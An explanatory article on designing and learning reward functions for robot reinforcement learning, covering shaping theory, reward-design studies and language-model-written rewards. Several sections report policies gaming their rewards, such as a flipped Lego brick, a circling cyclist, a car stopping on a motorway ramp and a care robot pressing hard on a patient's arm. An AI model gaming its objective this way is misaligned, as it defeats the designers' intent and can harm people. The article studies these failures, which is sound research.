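# Learning robust reward functions for robots, and how reward design affects what they learn

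## Reward functions and how they fail in robot training

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule called the reward function scores each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. Robotics researchers use this method for skills that are hard to program directly, such as grasping, walking or spinning a pen between the fingers. Designing a reward function for a complicated task is also hard, because the robot learns whatever brings in reward, which may not be what the designer intended. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to infer the function from data instead, such as recordings of a person doing the task. It is still unsettled whether this prevents the failures or just makes them harder to detect.

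### A cube on a table

The open-source robot arm simulator robosuite includes a task in which an arm has to lift a small cube off a table. By default the arm gets 20 commands a second for 1,000 steps, so one attempt, or episode, lasts 50 seconds.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the angles and speeds of the joints and the position and orientation of the cube. An action is the command for one step, such as moving the hand down a little or closing the gripper. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and training changes only the policy. The dynamics are how the arm and the cube move from one state to the next after an action. They depend on friction, the cube's weight and the strength of the motors, so a heavier cube changes the dynamics even if the reward function stays the same.

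Training tries to maximise the total discounted reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule of thumb: rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 that is about 100 steps, or five seconds of the cube task. With γ = 0.9 it is half a second, which is probably too short for a good grasp to get any credit for the lift that comes after it.

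### Rewarding success or rewarding progress

robosuite offers two reward functions for the cube. The sparse one is 2.25 when the cube is off the table and zero otherwise. The dense one adds up three terms: between 0 and 1 for bringing the hand close to the cube, 0.25 for gripping it, and 1 for lifting it. Both have the same maximum.

The sparse reward specifies exactly what the designer wants, but it makes learning slow. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never lifts anything, so its reward is almost always zero. Devidze (2024) explains in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a learner that receives no reward signal has nothing to update on and keeps acting at random until it happens to receive one.

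When a robot is rewarded only for success, how well it learns depends on how likely it is to succeed by chance. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrated this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a simple problem in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and each step earns a reward of −1 until the row matches a target. A standard algorithm could solve it only for rows of up to 13 bits. They then trained a simulated arm on three tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking a box up and placing it) and rewarded it only for success. Standard training solved none of them.

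Their fix left the reward sparse. If the arm pushed the box to the wrong spot, the algorithm stored the episode a second time as though that spot had been the target, which turned the failure into an example of reaching a target. With this change the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly, and the bit-flipping program handled 50 bits. The picking-up task still needed some help, so the box started in the gripper in half of the training episodes.

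Sparse rewards don't always hinder learning this much. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task is to turn a crystal to a target orientation inside a measuring instrument. Training with a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the target was slower than with a dense reward, but reached the same final performance over five runs. Presumably random turning hits the right orientation often enough to get learning started, whereas random arm movements very rarely pick up a box.

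A dense reward gives the learner feedback from the start of training, but it also creates openings for unwanted behaviour. In the robosuite task, an arm that grips the cube and never lifts it can collect up to 1.25 of the 2.25 points at every step. The best possible policy still lifts the cube, since lifting adds a full point. But training algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and they can get stuck at gripping because it can already earn more than half the maximum, while an attempt to lift might drop the cube and lower the reward.

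Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem for a soccer robot. The natural reward is for scoring goals. If the designer adds a reward for getting the ball, the robot may earn more by collecting that reward over and over.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that more feedback doesn't always help a robot learn. They tried dense rewards based on the distance between the object and its target, and every version failed on all three of their arm tasks, with or without the relabelling trick. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. They attribute this to clumsy pushes, which usually send the box the wrong way and lower the reward, so an arm that can't yet push precisely does better by leaving the box alone. Another reason they give is that the dense rewards didn't measure the same thing as the actual test of success. They tried only simple formulas,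 though, and note that successful dense rewards for hard manipulation tasks tend to be more complicated.

One compromise is to keep the success reward and add a progress signal. *DenseReward* (2026) does this on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, using a progress signal learned by a neural network. Over 500 test trials, the results were "competitive or improved" compared with the success reward alone, so the extra signal did not help everywhere.

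### The reward is not the task metric

The designer also needs a measure for judging the trained robot, called the task metric, which is separate from the reward. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines both for a simulated task in which an arm picks up a cube and holds it still at a marked point. One function tests for success, which requires the cube to be within 2.5 centimetres of the mark and the arm to be nearly motionless. Another function computes the dense reward, which gives up to 1 point for having the hand near the cube, 1 for gripping it, up to 1 for bringing the gripped cube near the mark, and up to 1 for keeping still once the cube is in place. On full success, the reward is 5 instead of the sum of these points.

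A policy that grips the cube and holds it 3 centimetres from the mark gets about 1 for the hand, 1 for the grip and 0.85 for being close to the mark. That totals 2.85 per step, though the policy never succeeds. A second policy tries to bring the cube to the mark. It succeeds in 45% of episodes and gets 5 per step from then on, but in the other 55% it drops the cube and waits beside it for 1 per step. It averages 2.8 per step, so the reward function ranks it below the policy that always fails. The gap would be far larger if the training program ended each episode at the first success, because the second policy would collect no reward after succeeding.

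The metric also has to be chosen carefully, because a poor one can be as misleading as a bad reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that scored well on its benchmark for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. In *Support2Sim*, Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) trained their policies by imitation, with no reward, but still needed a metric. They counted a placement as successful only if the arm had let go, the object stayed put and nothing around it had been disturbed.

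With the two separated, the designer's job has an exact statement, the reward design problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes the reward code, take it from a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues. Let M be the robot's world (its states, actions and dynamics), let A_M(R) be the policy that comes out when a given training algorithm runs in that world with reward R, and let F be the task metric. The problem is to choose the R that makes

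F(A_M(R))

as large as possible.

This definition allows R to differ from F. R can also be F itself, but F is often only a success test, which gives the arm zero reward until it succeeds. The formula also includes the training algorithm, so a reward can only be judged together with the algorithm that uses it. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can do well or badly depending on the algorithm, and even on its settings. Measuring how good a reward is under this definition requires training a policy with it and evaluating the result, so testing each guess takes a lot of computation.

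### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. A classic failure comes from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it, so the cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

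Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. If each earlier step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a forward step gains 2 points overall, while a backward step still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point, and a cyclist with unlimited time can repeat that forever.

The repair is to take the bonus back when the progress is undone. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Then replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

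r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, so the round trip totals −2, the same as without a bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this form of shaping never changes which policy is best. Adding up the discounted extra terms over an episode shows why. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the γΦ(s₁) cancels. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the robot started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If an episode stops at a step limit, a term for the last state also remains, and the argument then holds only if the potential is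 zero wherever an episode can end.

They also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that is safe whatever the dynamics are. Any other bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

For the cube, Φ could be the negative of the distance between hand and cube. The arm would then gain reward by approaching the cube and lose that reward by retreating. Waiting right beside the cube would earn nothing, whereas robosuite's dense reward gives the arm a point for this at every step.

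The theorem shows that shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't cover how quickly training finds that policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the task's own rewards and the learner's initial value estimates, and that adding a constant to the potential can improve it. The ideal potential would be the total reward obtainable from each state, but a designer who knew that would have nearly solved the task already. If the original reward is wrong, the shaped reward is wrong too, because both have the same best policy. When a robot learns its reward from demonstrations, the learned reward can include unintended shaping terms that cause problems once the dynamics change.

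### How rewards fail

It is worth keeping three kinds of failure apart, because they need different remedies.

The reward function can be wrong, so that the policy earns high reward while doing something the designer did not want, as the circling cyclist did. This is a specification failure, and more training tends to make it worse.

A reward can match the designer's intent and still be too hard to optimise. The arm with the success-only reward, for example, scores badly on both the reward and the metric, and a better way of exploring, such as the relabelling trick, can fix this without changing the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats reward design as a trade-off between ease of optimisation and fidelity to the designer's intent, since the extra terms that make a reward easier to optimise can also pull it away from that intent. Roy likewise finds that learning efficiently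 and staying true to the intent often conflict.

A learned reward can also be right on its training data and wrong elsewhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes how this happens when a reward is trained to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the current policy's. In its simplest form, such a reward ends up scoring each action by how well it matches what the expert would have done. This works in the expert's environment, but if the environment changes so that those actions no longer accomplish the task, the reward still scores them highly. The failure is hard to detect beforehand because tests in the original environment don't reveal it.

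### Where learned rewards come from

Robotics researchers learn rewards mainly from demonstrations, pairwise comparisons and examples of success.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot's arm, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. Its weakness is that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. The standard version also assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally, but few people steer a robot arm optimally.

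Comparisons ask less of people. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the network being trained gives to the steps of clip A. If the two clips have equal sums, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's sum is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Only the difference between the sums matters, so adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the prediction for two equally long clips, and comparing such clips can't determine what the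 constant should be. This is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but when an episode can end early, the constant can determine whether the robot gets more reward by finishing or by prolonging the episode.

Success examples are the easiest to collect, since they are just pictures of the finished state, such as the cube held in the air. A classifier learns to tell these from other pictures, and its confidence that a picture shows the finished state becomes the reward. The pictures don't show how to reach that state or what the robot should avoid breaking on the way. The robot may also find a state that only looks finished, for instance by holding its hand between the camera and a cube still on the table.

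### What "robust" means

Papers on learned rewards use the word "robust" for at least three different properties, and a reward can have one without the others.

Fu and colleagues use "robust" to mean robust to changes in dynamics. A reward learned with one robot in one setting should still produce good behaviour when it is used to train a new policy, for example for a robot with a damaged leg or in a rearranged maze. Changes in what the robot sees, such as different lighting, cause a similar problem for rewards computed from camera images.

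Robustness to a changed demonstrator means that the learned reward stays much the same whether an expert or a beginner gives the demonstrations, and no matter who makes the comparisons.

Robustness to a policy that optimises against the reward is probably the hardest kind to achieve. A reward function can score recorded attempts accurately and still fail when a policy is trained on it, because the recordings contain only what somebody happened to try. During training, the policy tries a huge number of new behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, including any that score well by mistake. The reward function can fail if the policy finds even one kind of error that never appeared in the test recordings.

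## Reviews and experiments on people who write rewards by hand

### The flipped Lego brick

Designers usually arrive at a reward function by writing one, watching what the robot learns and changing it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, left an unusually clear record of this. Working at DeepMind, they trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm made no progress. They then wrote rewards for the earlier stages as well:

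| Term | When the arm earns it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Distance to the brick | Rises as the hand gets closer | 0 to 0.125 |
| Distance to the stacking site | Rises as the held brick nears the second one | 0.25 to 0.5 |

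With only the grasping and stacking terms, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching helped it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also included the two distance terms.

The team saw several unexpected behaviours along the way. Sometimes the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Sometimes it held the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. It also flipped the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Presumably flipping the brick raised that point without lifting the brick.

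The flipped brick resulted from an error in the reward function, which gave credit for a grasp that never happened. Holding on to the brick instead of stacking it is a different problem, similar to gripping the cube without lifting it. The reward per step is four times as high for stacking as for grasping, so the best policy still stacks, but training can get stuck before reaching that policy.

Popov and colleagues also avoided most of this reward writing by starting each episode somewhere along a successful attempt by an already trained policy, so that the arm was often close to finishing. The arm then learned the task within a million steps from the success reward alone. This method requires a policy or a human demonstrator that can already do the task.

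The flipped brick has become a standard example in collections of "specification gaming", which means satisfying the literal specification of a task without achieving its purpose. DeepMind (2020) attributes such cases to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The collections show what kinds of failure are possible but not how common they are, because people contribute the striking cases and nobody keeps a matching list of rewards that worked. Estimating a failure rate requires gathering reward functions without knowing in advance which ones are bad.

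### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details.

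They applied eight sanity checks. Four of them look for faults in the reward itself:

- Does it include shaping terms without any guarantee that these leave the best policy alone?
- Does it rank pairs of trips differently from how people would?
- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Does it reward a loophole that trained policies exploit?

The other four checks are whether the reward leaves out something that matters, whether it counts the same outcome twice, whether it came from trial and error, and whether the paper describes the learning problem completely. Failing one of these is only a warning sign.

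Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. The researchers could calculate the total reward for both trips under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

A designer can easily write a reward that accidentally ranks a crashed trip above staying parked. Suppose the reward gives 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and deducts 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car earns zero.

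A bigger penalty fixes the ranking, but it may still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. If the designer raises the penalty to 150, the crashed trip totals −100, a successful one totals 100, and p is 0.5. The reward function therefore gives a car that crashes on every second trip, or once every 15 kilometres, no lower a score than a parked one. The designer would need a penalty of about 5 million points to require at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes.

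By this measure, even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,000 to close the gap.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty small, since a policy that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start from a better policy or gradually raise the penalty to its proper value as the driving improves.

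They also found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely used shaping, and none of these separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

The review analyzed the reward functions without retraining any driving policies. A policy trained on one of these rewards might drive carefully, since arriving safely usually scores higher than crashing. But while the policy can't yet drive safely, the reward gives it no reason to stay parked. The sample is small and covers only driving, so "seven of nine" is not an estimate for robotics in general.

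Eight of the ten teams in the review described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error, adjusting weights or terms until the policy looked satisfactory. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and they think trial and error may be why, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will fix the reward. But subtler faults are easier to miss, and the reward can end up fitted to the algorithm and the short training runs that the designer used while adjusting it.

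### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this worry experimentally in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then studied Hungry Thirsty, a task about as simple as a reward design problem can be.

A simulated creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The designer chooses just four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

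The team began with a computer experiment on 5,196 such reward functions. They trained policies with each one, ranked the rewards by how well the policies did on the task metric, and repeated this with different settings of the learning algorithm. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. A smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. So a reward's performance with one setup was almost useless for predicting its performance with another.

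Next they asked 30 people to design a reward themselves. The participants came from four American research universities and had all studied or used reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a 10-dollar bonus for the ten best results. The first 12 people struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the rest used a 4 × 4 grid.

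Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that most participants (83%) scored each situation by how good it seemed at that moment. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though each number looks reasonable. Leaving to find food is risky because, if the food is nine steps away, the creature has only about a 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty again.

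Understanding the problem didn't always prevent it. Another participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the creature at the water, yet their own reward function gave 0.5 for this state and failed when the food was in the opposite corner.

Booth and colleagues also reported that 68% of participants, or 15 of the 22 they could assess, overfitted their reward to the algorithm. They counted someone as overfitting if a reward the person had tried and rejected beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case the rejected reward scored about 138,000 and the submitted one about 1,000. The 68% is less reliable than the 53%, because the threshold is only four extra steps without hunger per episode, and testing several rejected rewards with three algorithms gave many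 chances to reach it.

In this study, 97% of participants added shaping to their rewards, although every algorithm available to them could learn from the task metric itself. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, a fixed one that states the task and one that the designer may adjust to help the algorithm learn. Singh and colleagues' definition of the reward design problem also separates the two.

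The study can't show how often robotics teams make these mistakes. Its participants worked for an hour on a toy problem, while a professional team has months and can watch its robot, but real rewards also have many more parts. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines rewards that combine a main task with extra requirements, such as staying out of lava. The policy ignores a requirement if its weight is too low and neglects the task if the weight is too high. Trying seven values for each weight takes 7 combinations for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. For requirements like "walk naturally", some teams avoid the weights by learning a style reward from motion-capture recordings.

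### Stronger policies can do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a slightly wrong reward leads to a only slightly wrong policy, and whether better algorithms reduce the damage. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed training rewards and kept a separate task metric for each. Some rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one measured a goal in only part of the environment. They then made the policies stronger, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

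For five of the nine rewards, the task metric fell as the policies got stronger. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. The clearest example is a car joining a busy motorway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

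Stronger policies didn't always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the reward favored surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the metric was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

Two other results bear on designing rewards by trial and error. In another version of Riverraid, the task metric improved at first and then declined with further training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers choose a reward after short runs and then train with it for longer. If so, they could choose a reward before the decline becomes visible. Pan and colleagues also checked whether the training reward and the task metric rose and fell together across 30 runs of each policy. In most cases they did, even where stronger policies went wrong, so comparing the two on sample runs can falsely reassure a designer.

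They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had approved. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five test problems.

Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed rewards on purpose, so the figure of five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often ordinary designers fail. None of the tasks involved a robot arm or a walking robot. The experiments do show that the same mistake in a reward can be harmless with a weak policy and serious with a strong one, so a successful test with today's policy is limited evidence that the reward will work for a better policy trained later.

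### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers make mistakes, the robot could take their reward function less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. If the robot follows the reward literally, it drives through the lava.

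The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares on the robot's route. Let w be the weights that the designer really wants, v the weights she wrote down, and M the training environment. Let φ(v) be the average feature totals of the routes that v produces in M. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in M:

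P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v))

The number β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she writes at random, and a large β means she almost always picks the best available weights. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ(u)) over every set of weights u she could have written. There is no lava in M, so the lava total is zero whatever she writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the top and bottom of the fraction. The robot learns something about dirt and grass, but its beliefs about lava stay as they were before it saw her reward.

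The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose a route across lava is worth 5 points plus the unknown lava weight, and a detour is worth 3. A robot that reads the reward literally sets the unknown weight to zero and crosses the lava. If the robot instead considers lava weights of 2, 0 and −10 all possible, the lava route is worth −5 in the worst case, so it takes the detour.

In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method drove into lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when a sensor was misleading. In one test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, and the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The method still helped, but all the robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier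 to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the robots using the method did worse because they had to interpret the reward through the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The method needs a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve many planning problems to interpret a single reward. No person wrote a reward in these experiments, so they don't test whether the formula describes real designers.

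The Hungry Thirsty study offers some indirect evidence on that. Many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, like the designers Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind. But their formula treats mistakes as random, while the participants tended to make the same mistake of scoring each moment on its own. If a reward is wrong even in the environments the designer considered, treating it as good evidence about those environments could repeat the error.

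### One environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same idea to make the designer's work easier. Normally a designer looks for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and fixing one environment often breaks another. They let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined the results:

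P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) · P(v₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(v_N | w, M_N)

Each factor comes from the formula for a single environment. Weights that explain all the written rewards reasonably well get a high probability, and the robot plans with the average.

They tested this with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Thirty designed rewards for five grid maps, and another 60 adjusted four sliders to design rewards for a simulated seven-joint arm moving around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced regret by 69.8%, where regret is how much true reward the robot loses in new environments compared with the best possible behaviour.

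In further experiments over a wider range of grid maps, separate design took 25.7% less time and gave 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each map contained some but not all of the relevant terrain types. When every map contained all five, the designer had to weigh them all at once anyway, and the two methods did about equally well. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

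These are the largest human experiments on any of the remedies here, but the task left out one of the hardest parts of reward design, which is working out what you want the robot to do. Participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that reproduced it. The robot also used a planner that found a good path for any weights, so participants didn't have to deal with a learning algorithm that gets stuck.

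### Looking for environments where the reward fails

Both of these methods depend on which environments the designer looks at. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have a program choose them. After each version of the reward, the program estimates which intended rewards are still plausible and searches for the environment where the designer's next revision would narrow them down the most. The designer then revises the reward to handle that environment too.

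The researchers tested the program on a simplified driving task in which a car has to move into the left lane among traffic cones and other cars that drive at constant speed. The participants were 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution. The participants revised their rewards over four rounds, with three ways of choosing the next environment: the program's choice, a random choice, and the most crowded road. The study produced 36 reward designs.

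Since nobody knew the experts' true reward, He and Dragan scored the results on seven violation criteria, such as colliding, leaving the road and stopping. Neither the experts' rewards nor the program included these criteria. The rewards designed with the program's help led to the fewest violations on new roads.

The program often chose roads that did not look the hardest. In one case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Crowded roads tended to repeat difficulties the experts had already dealt with. In some of the most useful examples, the car broke none of the seven rules. In one of these, it passed another car with almost no room to spare. A checklist of violations would have missed these examples, which is a reason not to treat the violation count as a full measure of good driving.

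The method needs a simulator and a realistic supply of environments, and it can only propose situations that the simulator contains. Before each question, it also has to work out the best behaviour for many candidate rewards in many candidate environments. He and Dragan could do this quickly because their driving model was simple. Training a policy by reinforcement learning for every combination would take far too long, and they leave that problem open.

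### Checking a reward before training

Designers would save a lot of time if they could spot a bad reward without training a policy on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person looks at pairs of recorded attempts and says which one in each pair is better. The program adds up the reward for each attempt and checks whether the totals agree with the person:

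σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward function scores as ties, and Y₀ counts those that only the person scores as ties. If they agree on 12 of 15 pairs, disagree on 3 and have no ties, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Full agreement gives 1 and full disagreement gives −1. This is a systematic version of comparing a crash with a parked car.

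Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's choice for each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

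Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The first group also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in landing rates was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small and the results varied widely. With five people, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 percentage points, the second group must have had one person whose reward worked almost every time and four whose rewards almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled. The "expert" who made the comparisons was also one of the researchers, so the study doesn't show what happens when that person is unsure or inconsistent.

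A high score, like any test on recorded attempts, reflects only the behaviour in the clips, but training may lead the policy to other behaviour. To address this, Muslimani and colleagues trained policies on each final reward and counted the landings.

Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Some researchers now hand this cycle of writing and revising to a language model. Muslimani and colleagues instead had a program learn the reward directly from the comparisons, using a smooth version of the coefficient:

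average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function keeps each pair's contribution between −1 and 1, so one mistaken comparison can't dominate the training. The number α controls how sharply that contribution responds to a difference in reward. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, rewards trained this way did at least as well as those trained with the usual Bradley–Terry method. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they also captured differences between driving styles more clearly.

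## Benchmark comparisons of rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to write and revise reward functions. A reward function for a simulated robot is usually a short program, so a model that writes code well can propose one. In most comparisons, these rewards train better policies than human-written ones, at least by the benchmarks' own measures.

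### How the loop works

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduced a benchmark called BIRD, shows one round of the process on a task in which a simulated arm has to press a button:

1. The language model reads about the task and the simulator and writes eight reward functions. It doesn't see the reference reward, which is the reward function that comes with the task.
2. A program checks that each candidate runs without errors. All eight passed.
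3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each candidate for a million steps.
4. The system scores the policies. The best one pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in 0%.
5. The system keeps the best reward and shows the language model how each of its terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, changed during training. The model writes revised versions, and the next round begins.

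The same model wrote all eight rewards for the same task, and the difference between them showed only after training. In a later experiment, the BIRD team tried to filter out bad candidates before training by checking that each reward gave an expert's attempts a higher score than random behaviour. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates. Language models apparently avoid errors this crude, so the outcome depends mostly on training and on how the system selects the final reward.

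### Eureka and Text2Reward

The pattern of writing and ranking rewards in repeated rounds comes from Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2023. Eureka wrote 16 candidate reward functions per round for five rounds and ranked them by the task metric. It also reported each reward term's progress to the language model. When the researchers reported only the task metric, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

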